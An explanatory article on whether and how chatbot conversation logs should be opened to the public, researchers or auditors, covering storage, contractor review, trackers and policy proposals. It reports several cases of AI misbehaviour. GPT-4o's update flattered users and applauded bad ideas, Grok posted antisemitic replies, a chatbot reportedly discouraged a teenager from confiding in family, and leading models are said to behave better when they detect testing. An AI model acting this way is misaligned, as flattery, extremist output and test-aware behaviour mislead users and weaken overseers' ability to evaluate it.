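# Publishing conversations between people and AI chatbots: public logs, oversight and privacy

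## What a chatbot log contains and who can read it now

An AI chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. People use chatbots to draft letters, write software, look up symptoms and talk through private troubles. The company that runs a chatbot, its provider, keeps a conversation log, which records what the user and the chatbot wrote along with details such as the time, the model and the account. Hardly anyone outside the provider can read the logs, so the public has little way to check what chatbots tell people. Some people therefore want providers to open the logs to everyone, to researchers or to auditors, while others want conversations to stay as confidential as letters.

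The logs cover a sizeable part of humanity. OpenAI counted a total of 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026 (OpenAI, *DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026). A month later Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that the Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users, up 350 million in a year (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). Adding the two figures together would be misleading, because one is weekly and the other monthly, and many people presumably use both services.

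### What the provider stores

In an invented example, a woman called Maria tells a chatbot at 11.40 one evening that her landlord wants her out by the end of the month. She mentions that she is three months pregnant and has not told her employer. She attaches a photograph of the landlord's letter and asks whether the notice is lawful. The chatbot replies that the rules depend on where she lives, that the notice looks too short, and that a tenants' advice centre could confirm this.

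That is the part Maria sees. The log also holds the photograph, which shows her address and the landlord's name, and a title generated by the software, such as "Eviction notice during pregnancy". The model used other text to produce its reply too. *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) explains that a chatbot service combines the user's request with the earlier part of the chat and with system instructions, which the provider writes to steer the model's behaviour. The service sends all this text, called the context window, to the model. Many services add "memories" to it. Some are facts that the user asked the chatbot to keep, as when Maria told it to remember that she is a nurse. The provider's software infers others from past chats, for instance that she works nights and has a small son.

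Chatbot logs also contain technical details. Christakis's legal study of five chatbot services, *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026), lists device and browser identifiers, IP address, rough location, timestamps, account identifiers and any flags from safety software. The list in Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) is longer. Depending on the permissions and features in use, Gemini may also collect contacts, call and message logs, screen content and data from connected apps.

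An outsider would need much of this information to judge the reply to Maria. They would need the model version to tell whether a bad answer came from a model that the provider has since replaced, and the memories and system instructions to tell why the chatbot answered her as it did. But the memories and account details would also make Maria easiest to find.

Social media posed a milder version of the problem because outsiders could collect and study public posts, with or without the company's help. Other people don't come across a chatbot's replies to a user. Researchers can send test questions, but the answers may differ from what the chatbot told Maria when it had her saved memories and ten earlier messages in context. Search engines are a closer comparison because they also receive private questions. But Christakis argues that chatbot conversations are more intimate, since a search query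 is a fragment, while a chatbot user explains the situation behind it, including their fears and who doesn't know yet.

### Staff and contractors

Software scans conversations before any person reads them. Providers run classifiers, which are programs that score text for signs of forbidden use, and Anthropic may keep a chat longer if its classifiers flag it. OpenAI allows authorised staff and outside service providers to open user content to investigate abuse or a security incident, give support, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, to improve its models. It says it logs every such access. Google uses human reviewers for safety work even on the chats of people who have turned off activity saving. Conversations can also leave the company when a provider reports a user to the police, or when a court or the police demand a log.

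Contractors who rate chatbot replies read conversations that no safety system has flagged. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the technology news site 404 Media, used leaked internal documents and real prompts to describe how OpenAI employs hundreds of these contractors. The material they review can include whole conversations, each with a "user memories summary", an overview of the person's past use that sometimes includes a location, according to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*. The reviewer writes down what the user was trying to do, then criticises several versions of the reply and scores them from one to seven. OpenAI wants replies with less flattery, fewer emojis and no pretence of human experience. Reviewers flag only obvious factual mistakes, as Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* noted.

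Reviewers do not see usernames. Before a conversation reaches them, a program called Privacy Filter removes names, addresses, emails and phone numbers. OpenAI told 404 Media that the filter can miss unusual identifying details and information that is personal only in context, particularly in short conversations. Such a filter might well remove Maria's address and her landlord's name but leave the facts that she is a pregnant night-shift nurse with a small son and an eviction notice. The memories summary compounds the problem by adding facts she disclosed on other days for other reasons.

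It is disputed whether users knew. In some of the conversations 404 Media saw, users had asked ChatGPT to keep the exchange secret. OpenAI did not directly say whether it had told users about the contractors. After publication, it pointed to a help page that mentions human review for improving models, and Tom's Hardware found that this notice was at least two years old. So OpenAI had disclosed the practice, but where few people would see it. Two days after the report, two users filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI had misled them about the privacy of their chats (Konnath, 2026, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

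Christakis collected the five services' policies and screens in February 2026 and found that every provider reserved the right to have people review chats, but only Gemini warned users about this in the chat interface. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it has people review real conversations. According to *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, in the Russian-language outlet The Insider, Anthropic does this only for users who allow their chats to be used to improve its models, and removes account identifiers first. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits the personal information its contractors see, though those working on personalisation may see some.

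Contractors already read some chatbot conversations, which weakens the objection that outside access would let strangers read them for the first time. More people reading them could still do harm, because members of the public who read a published log, unlike contractors, are not bound by confidentiality terms.

### Trackers on chatbot websites

Other companies receive parts of conversations through trackers, code that a website's owner adds to the site to measure visits, record how people use it or target advertising. Two research groups measured this sharing on chatbot sites in 2026.

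Jazlan and colleagues opened new accounts on 20 popular chatbots, typed the same request into each ("pregnancy test near me") and recorded the traffic that left the browser. They searched it for the request, the chat's web address and the account's name and email, in plain and in scrambled form. Seventeen of the 20 chatbots sent information to at least one outside company. Fifteen of them sent the address or identifier of the conversation, which singles out a chat without giving its text. Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn also sent readable text from both sides of the exchange to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that lets site owners replay a visitor's session. Seven of the services offered a private mode, in which the researchers saw neither content nor identity reach any outside company.

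A second study, *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2027), tested 42 sites in May 2026, of which 25 were general chatbots and 17 were built for education, health or law. The researchers asked more than one question on each site and moved back and forth between chats, because trackers often activate when a visitor clicks. Twenty-one sites sent conversation titles to trackers, and nine sent the user's exact words. Some health sites passed on a message about anxiety and poor sleep, and legal sites passed on a question about immigration status.

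The group also used a modified browser to work out how this happens. Trackers routinely read the title of a web page, which on a shop's site might be "Men's Running Shoes". A chatbot site gives each conversation its own page and builds the title from the user's question. An ordinary tracker on Maria's chatbot would therefore pick up "Eviction notice during pregnancy", even if nobody had set it up to spy on her. On all nine sites where the group tested individual actions, returning to an old chat was enough to send the title out, which a test with a single question can miss.

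Many of these records include a name or a close equivalent, such as an email address. Thirteen of the general chatbots leaked conversation titles or prompts, and eleven of those also sent the user's email address to a tracker. In eight cases, the same company received both the email address and the conversation data. AI Lawyer, a legal assistant, sent the title and email address in the same message to Meta and to ByteDance, TikTok's parent company.

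The numbers describe websites during a few weeks of one year. Bekos and colleagues measured from a single location in the eastern United States and accepted all tracking requests. Neither study covered mobile apps, and neither team could see what the receiving companies did with the data. ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, both leaked titles but have since removed the trackers responsible, and TheLawGPT corrected its settings after the researchers wrote to it.

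### How long providers keep conversations

OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Google's privacy notice and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* set out each company's terms for consumers.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved chats | Kept until the user deletes them | Automatic deletion after 18 months; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Kept under the user's control, with deletion possible at any time |
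| After the user deletes a chat | Erasure within 30 days, except for de-identified copies and for security or legal reasons | Copies that human reviewers have read stay for up to three years | Erasure from storage within 30 days, with exceptions for law, disputes and policy violations |
| Temporary or incognito chats | Up to 30 days; no training | 72 hours; no training | No training |
| Longer storage | Files saved separately stay after the chat is gone | Chats sent in with feedback: up to three years | De-identified chats for training: up to five years; flagged chats: two years; safety scores: seven years |

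"De-identified" here means the provider has removed or masked the details that point to a person. Training means using conversations to improve later models. Christakis found that all five services did this by default with consumer chats. Users can switch it off, but on at least two of the services, clicking the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button overrides that choice for the whole conversation. OpenAI does not train on business customers' content unless they agree. Since June 2026, Anthropic has kept all inputs to and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, on every platform, for safety work.

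These rules also limit what outside researchers could study. Companies erase deleted and temporary chats within days or weeks unless they have a legal duty to keep them, and people may well use these options for their most sensitive questions. If so, an archive opened a year later would under-represent the conversations that worry critics most. This is selection bias, the error that arises when the conversations in a sample differ from those left out.

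### From full publication to no outside access

Proposals for opening logs differ mainly in how much outsiders can see. Full publication would let anyone read Maria's conversation. A published sample would let anyone read some conversations while the rest stayed closed, so Maria's exposure would depend on how the publisher chose and cleaned the sample. Supervised access lets approved outsiders study logs under rules, without publishing them. A researcher might read Maria's exchange and report that the chatbot got the notice period wrong. An aggregate report gives counts or summaries of many conversations, so Maria's might be counted as one of that month's housing questions. With no outside access, only the provider and the companies it works with can see logs, apart from what the law requires them to disclose or what users make public themselves, for instance through a share link, a web address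 where anyone can read a copy of one conversation.

Publishing logs can sometimes be less risky than restricting access to them. Publishing a few hundred conversations that people have checked by hand could expose fewer users than giving supervised access to millions of logs behind a weak password. Oversight can also sometimes work better with less text. A monthly count can show a sudden rise in eviction questions that someone reading single chats would miss, but someone with access to the text still has to check whether Maria got a correct answer.

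## Who should see the conversations: the main proposals

### Letting anyone read them

At least one writer has argued outright for full publication. In February 2025, someone using the name syh proposed on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, that conversations with AI should be public, especially those in which the chatbot offers opinions, empathy or other subjective replies. The post has been little discussed, but it goes further than the better-known proposals.

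The argument is that chatbots shape what people believe in private, with replies fitted to the individual, so nobody else notices. On this view, everyone can interpret a conversation, unlike a model's code, so publishing conversations would let people debate and correct a chatbot's influence instead of leaving that power to a small elite. Companies would not have to release the models themselves, a step that syh expects them to resist for competitive reasons.

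There is good evidence for the first step. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after chatting for about nine minutes with a model that had been told which side to argue. On average, they ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's side than people in a control group. Conversation was also 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, summarised a companion study in *Nature* that found a smaller effect on voting. After about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris,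 likely Trump voters had moved 3.9 points towards her.

These were paid participants talking to models that had been instructed to persuade them. The experiments show what a chatbot can do under those conditions, but not how often ChatGPT or Gemini nudges someone who came for help with a letter. Real logs could show that, which is probably the best argument for syh's idea. The effects also fade. In one of the 2025 experiments, participants kept around two fifths of the original shift in opinion a month after talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. In a later series, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues went back to participants after five to ten months and found that a shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026).

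The second step is weaker, at least where it concerns personalisation. In the 2025 experiments, some models received the participant's starting opinion and their reasons for it, and some also received nine facts such as age and party. Personalising added 0.43 points on average, and no method added as much as one point. How a company had trained its model mattered far more. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points. If a chatbot pushes everybody in much the same direction, outsiders can find that out by testing it on volunteers, without publishing Maria's chats. But none of the conversations in the experiments ran beyond ten turns, and after a year a chatbot may have stored far more than nine facts about Maria, so the experiments don't establish what effect that kind of familiarity has.

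The 2026 experiments cast doubt on the claim that everyone can interpret a conversation. They covered 18,978 conversations, in which models were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. Listeners were poor judges of accuracy. They were hardly more likely to feel that a persuader had lied or made things up when a larger share of the persuader's claims were false (the correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). False claims were also linked as strongly as true ones to a feeling of having learned a lot.

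A stranger reading the log afterwards is in a better position, because they aren't being persuaded, they can look things up, and others can correct them. But no reader would have spotted the most worrying pattern in the 2025 data from a single chat, which is that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues found this by using AI models to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and they checked a sample of the ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. They could measure persuasion only because they had asked people's opinions before and after the chats. Maria's log would show what the chatbot told her and perhaps how she answered, but it might not show whether she changed her mind.

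The last step assumes that people would read the conversations. If one in a thousand of ChatGPT's weekly users had a relevant conversation, 1.2 million would be added to the public collection every week. Most would go unread, and the ones that spread would presumably be the strangest or funniest. Companies would also find published conversations no easier to accept than published models. In 2023 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, trained a freely available model on 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, and for about $300 produced a competitor that came close to ChatGPT in quality. Nicholas (2024), in *Grounding AI Policy*, a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights organisation in Washington, cites the case to explain why companies guard their logs.

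### Deciding what counts as an opinion

Suppose Maria's chatbot had also said it was sorry she was going through this, and that she might want to tell her employer about the pregnancy soon. The first remark expresses empathy and the second is an opinion. "The notice looks too short" is a legal judgement, which some would also call an opinion. Any of these remarks could make the conversation a candidate for publication under syh's rule. Chatbots offer sympathy mostly to people in trouble, so the rule would tend to expose those people first.

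Someone has to decide which conversations become public. If the provider decides, it can withhold the ones that embarrass it. If users decide, they can withhold any they like, which makes the scheme voluntary. An independent reviewer would have to read the private conversations to find the ones that should be public. Software could do some of the sorting, but someone would still have to define which conversations should be public and check the borderline cases.

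Conversations that mix factual questions with requests for an opinion are harder still. Suppose Maria asks whether a medicine is safe in pregnancy and then whether she should stay with her partner. Publishing the whole exchange would reveal information about her health. Publishing only the chatbot's view of her partner would leave readers unable to judge it, since advice to leave could look reckless or sensible depending on what Maria had said. Timing is also a problem, because the chatbot's reply triggers publication, and by then Maria has already typed her question. A provider could avoid this by offering public and private modes and having the chatbot decline to give opinions in the private one. Maria would then know before typing whether her conversation could be published, but the chatbot could not tell her in confidence what it thought she should do.

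A rule aimed at subjective replies might pick the wrong conversations to publish, even if it sorted replies perfectly. Of the eight persuasion strategies in the 2025 experiments, loading the conversation with facts and evidence worked best, ahead of storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. In the 2026 series, the models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held them to human speed and message length, the number fell to about 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them. So a chatbot could greatly change someone's views through answers that all read as factual, and that conversation could stay private.

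### Counting the harm

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made a much narrower demand in a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They argued that the debate about AI's harms lacked data, and that nobody outside the companies knew how many people used chatbots to diagnose themselves or how often the answers were wrong. They wanted providers to publish transparency reports, as social media companies do. For each kind of harmful output, a company would define the harm, explain its detection method and report how often the harm occurs. It would also describe its safeguards and enforcement and present evidence on whether they work.

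They had three sources of harm in mind. A user may turn the tool against someone else, for example to make sexual images of a real person. A user may trust a wrong answer about medicine, money or law. Or the system may produce something harmful that nobody asked for, such as an invented accusation against a professor. The third kind is a reason not to rely on user caution alone, because someone a chatbot defames gains nothing if users learn to double-check its answers.

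The method is practical because a sample is enough to estimate how often chatbots make mistakes. Software could pick out conversations about housing law, and a lawyer could then judge whether Maria's chatbot got the notice period right. If experts checked 10,000 randomly chosen conversations and found errors in 2 per cent, the margin of error would be about 0.3 percentage points either way, however many millions the sample came from. But if something terrible happens in one conversation in a million, a random sample of 10,000 has a 99 per cent chance of missing it. To find such cases, the provider must search for them, and it can search only for the kinds of problem it has thought of.

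Narayanan and Kapoor expected companies to object that publishing would damage their reputations, show competitors how people use their products, and involve the cost of hiring experts and covering many languages. They thought the expense was justified, and pointed out that the purpose of publishing is to show how well companies prevent harm. They said governments should require companies to publish if they would not do so voluntarily.

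Nicholas also favours transparency reports, but disagrees about what they can measure. He thinks they are better suited to users' questions than to chatbots' replies, because replies vary with the wording of a question and with each user's settings. Counting questions is useful. For example, Google stopped Gemini from answering questions about elections after researchers found that chatbots were giving voters wrong information. Nicholas argues that nobody can tell whether this protected voters or left them less informed without knowing how many people had been asking. But variation in the replies is a reason to take a larger sample and describe it carefully. Leaving replies out would omit most of what Narayanan and Kapoor asked for.

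Counts can also mislead about why people ask questions. If a news story reports that a chatbot gave dangerous advice about a disease, questions about that disease may jump. Some will come from patients, some from curious people and some from people testing whether the chatbot still gets it wrong. Companies also choose what to report. When Nicholas wrote, Microsoft was the only company that had published a report after signing one of the government-backed transparency commitments, and he found it mostly marketing language and statistics without context.

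### Asking users for their conversations

Data donation, in which users choose to give their conversations to researchers, lets researchers follow one person and question the people involved, which they can't do with a count. Researchers at New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics argued for it in 2023 in *Beyond Red Teaming*, published by Tech Policy Press. Red teaming, which means trying to make a system misbehave so that its makers can fix it, shows how a chatbot might fail but not who uses it, for what, or with what results. Donors can also fill in a questionnaire, so researchers could relate what Maria asked to her age, politics or state of mind.

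They wanted the companies to make donating conversations easy. They had learned from a decade of collecting social media data that every extra instruction loses participants and makes the sample less typical. They also argued that donations would serve the companies' interests, because anyone can coax a bad reply out of a chatbot and post it, and without data on ordinary use the public will hear mainly about failures.

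Their privacy argument is less convincing, because a chatbot log can also contain information about other people. They reasoned that a donated social media feed includes other people's posts while a chatbot has no such social side, and that OpenAI's terms at the time gave users ownership of their prompts and the replies. Those terms settled ownership only between the user and OpenAI. Maria's log contains her landlord's name and letter, and may well contain things about her partner and her son, none of whom agreed to take part in a study. Her consent covers the largest share of the risk, but researchers would still need some way to protect the other people.

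Nicholas considers donation the least troubling option for privacy, but notes that donors may differ from other users. He proposes that companies build a channel for users to send chats to approved researchers and withdraw permission later. Companies could reject impostors but should not be able to block unflattering findings. He also wants the law to protect researchers who collect data with users' consent but without the company's. Facebook shut down a New York University project in which volunteers had installed a browser add-on to record the political ads they saw. The company cited its privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer regulator. The commission replied that the agreement did not forbid the project and accused Facebook of using privacy as a pretext.

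### Opening the company's own records

Providers' own logs would not depend on who volunteers. They could also reveal harms that nobody had thought to count. Nicholas gives the example of children eating laundry detergent capsules. People could notice and respond to that craze because it spread on public social media. If a chatbot started recommending something equally dangerous, the evidence would be spread across separate private conversations.

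He suggests several ways of giving researchers access to the conversations. A company could run their analyses for them, or let them work in a closed system that allows them to take out results but not raw conversations. It could also add random noise to the results, a technique called differential privacy that limits how much any one person's data can affect them. In 2024 he was unsure whether any of this would protect chatbot users well enough, and he recommended trials before anything larger. Even full logs don't always show what a user intends. A fraudster and somebody owed money by a friend might both ask for an email demanding payment of a bill, and their requests may look the same.

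The Center for Humane Technology, an American group that campaigns on the social effects of technology, returned to the question in August 2026 and proposed two routes. The first is for AI companies to build a common system through which researchers could put the same query to several companies' data. It would be modelled on Sentinel, which the US drug regulator uses to study the safety of medicines. Hospitals and insurers in Sentinel keep their records and send back only answers. At present, researchers need a contact inside an AI company to get access, cannot be sure that the data is complete, and may hesitate to publish bad news about a company whose goodwill they depend on. The second route is a much larger and safer donation system that would not need the companies' help. The group wants both because it doubts that it can count on the companies.

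It is also more specific about what researchers need, with single transcripts as the minimum. To study psychological effects, researchers would want to follow the same anonymous user across conversations, see what the chatbot's memory contributed, and link the chats to facts such as age, health scores or loneliness. The group's main example is Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. According to the court filings, he began using ChatGPT for homework and over several months came to confide in it, while it discouraged him from talking to his family. Someone who read only one evening's chat might have missed this change. The group advised the family's lawyers and has argued that ChatGPT contributed to his death, so it is not neutral, but its point about the need to follow users over time holds whatever a court decides about the cause.

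That point also weakens the case for testing chatbots on volunteers instead of reading real logs, because a nine-minute experiment can't reproduce months of confiding in a chatbot. Researchers can also simulate users by having an AI play the human. This can produce conversations of any length, but nobody knows how closely they resemble real ones, and leading models increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave better as a result.

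As with Maria's saved memories, the details that make these records useful would also make users easier to identify. The Center for Humane Technology accepts that users should be anonymous and asks for a common anonymization standard. It also says that leaving the data with the companies alone is riskier than opening it, but gives no estimate of either risk. A reader of its article objected that both routes would miss children.

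### What American lawmakers have proposed

The European Union's Digital Services Act already gives researchers rights to data from the largest platforms and search engines. How far those rights extend to chatbots depends on how regulators classify chatbots. The nearest American counterpart is the U.S. Senate's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2025), which Democrat Chris Coons and Republican Bill Cassidy introduced that December. Researchers would submit projects to the National Science Foundation, a federal research agency, and companies would have to cooperate with approved projects under strict privacy protections. Coons's office presented the bill as a law for social media companies in *Senators Coons, Cassidy, introduce bipartisan bill to boost social media transparency* (2026).

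The bill seems unlikely to help anyone study chatbots. Researchers could not request direct messages, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*. An earlier version from the U.S. Senate (2023) excluded "direct and private messages between users". Maria's chatbot is not a user, so read literally, that wording would protect a note to her sister but not what she told the chatbot. Lawmakers who want chatbot research would have to say so and decide what protection these conversations deserve.

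Other bills would give users more control over their logs. The People-First Chatbot Act, a bill for the U.S. Congress (2026), would require providers that retain logs to keep them in a form users can download and software can read. It would ban the sale of logs and, with some exceptions, their storage for more than five years. Users could also delete them, according to EPIC, a privacy organisation that helped write the model for such laws. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) describes a state bill based on the same model, which would generally limit storage to two years and restrict the use of logs for advertising, training and profiling. Its sponsors introduced it in October 2026, and it was still in committee in mid-November. Such laws would make donation easier, because Maria could download her history and pass it on. They would also shrink the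 archive available to researchers with direct access.

Some lawmakers prefer audits. The U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS ACT* (2026), from the Republican John Curtis and the Democrat Adam Schiff, would require independent audits of certain AI systems to protect children. In California, a bill by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks would require annual independent audits of companion chatbots, which people use for company and emotional support, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The children's privacy depends on what "audit" means, since an auditor might read real conversations or might only inspect a company's procedures and send test messages.

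An April 2026 Senate bill from Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Brian Schatz would let parents view their children's chat logs through family accounts, according to Republic World's *AI Companies May Soon be Required to Offer Parents Access*. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) reports that federal agencies would also study how chatbots affect children's mental health and development. A parent who reads a child's chats may be able to step in that evening, which no researcher can do. But parents could also see a child's questions about violence in their own home.

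### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Audience | Content released | Harm it could reveal | Main privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication (syh) | Anyone | Conversations, above all those with opinions or empathy | False or one-sided persuasion in individual chats | Strangers can read and copy what users disclosed, including facts about other people |
| Transparency reports (Narayanan and Kapoor; Nicholas) | Anyone | Counts, definitions and results of safeguards | Common errors and misuse that the provider looks for | Staff and experts read a sample |
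| Data donation (Tech Policy Press; Nicholas; Center for Humane Technology) | Researchers the user agrees to | Chats that the user chooses to give | Effects on people whom researchers can also question | Other people in the chats have not agreed |
| Direct access (Nicholas) | Approved researchers | Logs, or results computed from them | Harms across all users, including unexpected ones | Users may not have agreed |
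| Shared query system (Center for Humane Technology) | Researchers | Answers to queries across companies | Slow changes in a user, and differences between chatbots | Linking one person's chats makes that person easier to identify |
| Social media research bill (U.S. Senate) | Researchers with federal approval | Company data, excluding direct messages | Effects of large platforms, perhaps including their chatbots | Chatbot conversations may fall outside the exclusion |
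| Audits (U.S. Senate; California Legislature) | Independent auditors | Whatever the audit requires | Failures to protect children | Auditors may read children's chats |
| Parental access (Cruz and Schatz) | Parents | Their own child's log | Immediate danger to that child | The child cannot confide without the parents knowing |

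## What outsiders have learned by reading conversations

These proposals rest on the assumption that outsiders would learn something useful from reading conversations. Some outsiders have already been able to read them. On the social network X, anyone can tag xAI's Grok in a discussion and it replies in a public post, which is close to what syh wanted for all chatbots. Journalists and researchers have also read private chats that users shared or donated.

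### Grok's failures on X

Early on Wednesday 14 May 2025, someone changed the instructions that steer Grok's replies on X. For a few hours that day, its replies kept mentioning "white genocide", a conspiracy theory about the killing of white South Africans, even when people had asked about something else. One of them ran a baseball podcast and wanted a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). People needed no training to see that something was wrong, and anyone who got a strange reply could find the same thing in Grok's replies to other people.

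xAI explained itself on Thursday. It dated the change to about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) carried the explanation before 5 a.m. UTC on Friday, so the company took less than two days to answer in public. It said that someone had got round its code review and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts (its standing instructions), change its review process and set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock, as SpaceDaily reported. The prompts then appeared on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

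But xAI did not name the person responsible or disclose how they had changed the model, as *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* pointed out. Grok produced a supposed copy of the offending instruction, but chatbots can make such things up. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February.

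The second, worse failure began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, when xAI installed an update. For the next 16 hours Grok posted antisemitic replies, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025). It praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". On 8 July an account called AF Post told its followers that Grok was doing this unprompted, in a post shown in PinkNews' *Musk's AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts after Grok rebrands itself* (2025). xAI responded the same day, at most about 19 hours after the update. It deleted posts, restricted Grok to answering with images, and thanked X's "millions of users" for helping it to find problems quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). The thanks flatter X, which has the same owner, but they are also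 something of an admission that xAI relied on users to find problems, even though it had promised its own monitoring team two months earlier.

Late on the Friday, xAI gave a fuller explanation, saying that the update had introduced "deprecated code" that made Grok susceptible to posts already on X, including extremist ones (Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*). The next day Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but too much "garbage" was coming in from the underlying model. These explanations involve different parts of the system, and nobody could tell which was right by reading Grok's posts. The prompts on GitHub might not have helped either, because by xAI's account the July fault came from other code.

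Public evidence can also disappear. In May the offending replies began to disappear from X after the backlash, and in July xAI removed posts itself. Screenshots and news stories preserved the worst of them, but later researchers have a less complete record. For *Asking Grok* (2026), Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs randomly sampled Grok's replies from 7 March to 28 May 2025, a period that includes the first episode. They had to leave out any exchange whose question or answer they could no longer retrieve, so their 169,137 exchanges include no replies that had disappeared by then.

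### Mistakes that cause no outcry

Anyone can read Grok's replies, but Bobek and colleagues found that they usually reached small audiences and seldom anyone beyond the person who had asked. More than three quarters of users in the sample had called on Grok only once. A wrong answer about where a photograph was taken will probably be seen only by the person who asked, unlike praise for Hitler, which spreads because it is shocking.

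Finding errors of that kind takes organised work. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected all 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests that people on X made to Grok and to the bot of Perplexity, an AI search company, between February and September 2025. When both bots rated the same post, one called it true and the other false 13.6 per cent of the time. Looking for these disagreements is a quick way to find errors, since at least one of the bots is probably wrong and nobody has to check the claim first. The team also compared the bots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the humans 54.5 per cent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 per cent, not far below the 64 per cent rate at which the fact-checkers agreed with each other.

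Other outsiders have also used Grok's public answers. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), by the Digital Forensic Research Lab, a group that studies online disinformation, assessed Grok's answers during the first days of the war. One case was an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, which reached more than 6.8 million views. Journalists at Indicator made a public dashboard, *Who gets Grokked the most*, which lists the posts that attract the most requests for a Grok fact-check and Grok's typical verdict on each. They advise against trusting Grok on any single piece of breaking news, but they use the number of requests as a sign that a post may contain a false claim that is spreading.

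None of these people needed xAI to open its logs, but they saw only what users were willing to ask in front of strangers. Maria would probably not have tagged Grok to say that she was pregnant and facing eviction. Politics came up in 38 per cent of the exchanges that Bobek and colleagues classified, and health in fewer than 9 per cent.

### A failure in private chats

On 25 April 2025, between the two Grok incidents that xAI blamed on unauthorised changes, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. The chatbot began to flatter people and applaud their bad ideas. Users could not see each other's chats, but they posted screenshots, and within about three days OpenAI had started to withdraw the update. OpenAI later explained the problem in more detail than xAI did. It said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that before the release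 some of its testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, while its other tests looked good.

So a fault in private chats came to light about as fast as the one in May on X, which suggests that people can discover a fault quickly even when the conversations aren't public. It was easier to notice because the flattery was obvious and a huge number of people got it at the same time. Public replies were easier to check, though. A journalist could open Grok's original post, read the question above it and see who else had received something similar, whereas a screenshot of a private chat may leave out an earlier message in which the user asked for praise. Neither public replies nor screenshots of private chats are a good way to find a fault that affects only a few people, or one that looks to each of them like an ordinary friendly answer.

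### Chats that users shared or donated

In November 2025 The Washington Post published an analysis of about 47,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had made public through share links. People talked about their emotions in about a tenth of the chats, and ChatGPT began its replies with "yes" or something similar almost ten times as often as with "no". That ratio fits the complaints about flattery, but it is impossible to tell from opening words alone whether a "yes" was flattery, the correct answer, or a polite way to begin when someone had asked for help with a letter.

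Shared chats are also unusual. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) searched 4.30 million conversations from three public collections for political content. Zu found it in 18.7 per cent of the chats that came from share links to ChatGPT and four other services, but in only 3.3 per cent of those in WildChat, a collection of chats from people who agreed to their release before using a public ChatGPT service. A quarter of the political messages in the shared chats expressed opinions or arguments, compared with 9.4 per cent across all three collections. Some of the gap may come from differences between the services and their users. Still, anyone who treated shared chats as typical could overestimate by several times how much people talk politics with chatbots.

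Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied harm rather than typical use in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They obtained the logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of them through a support group. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o. After reading the logs, they defined 28 things to look for, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot presenting itself as sentient, and used a Google model to check every message for each one.

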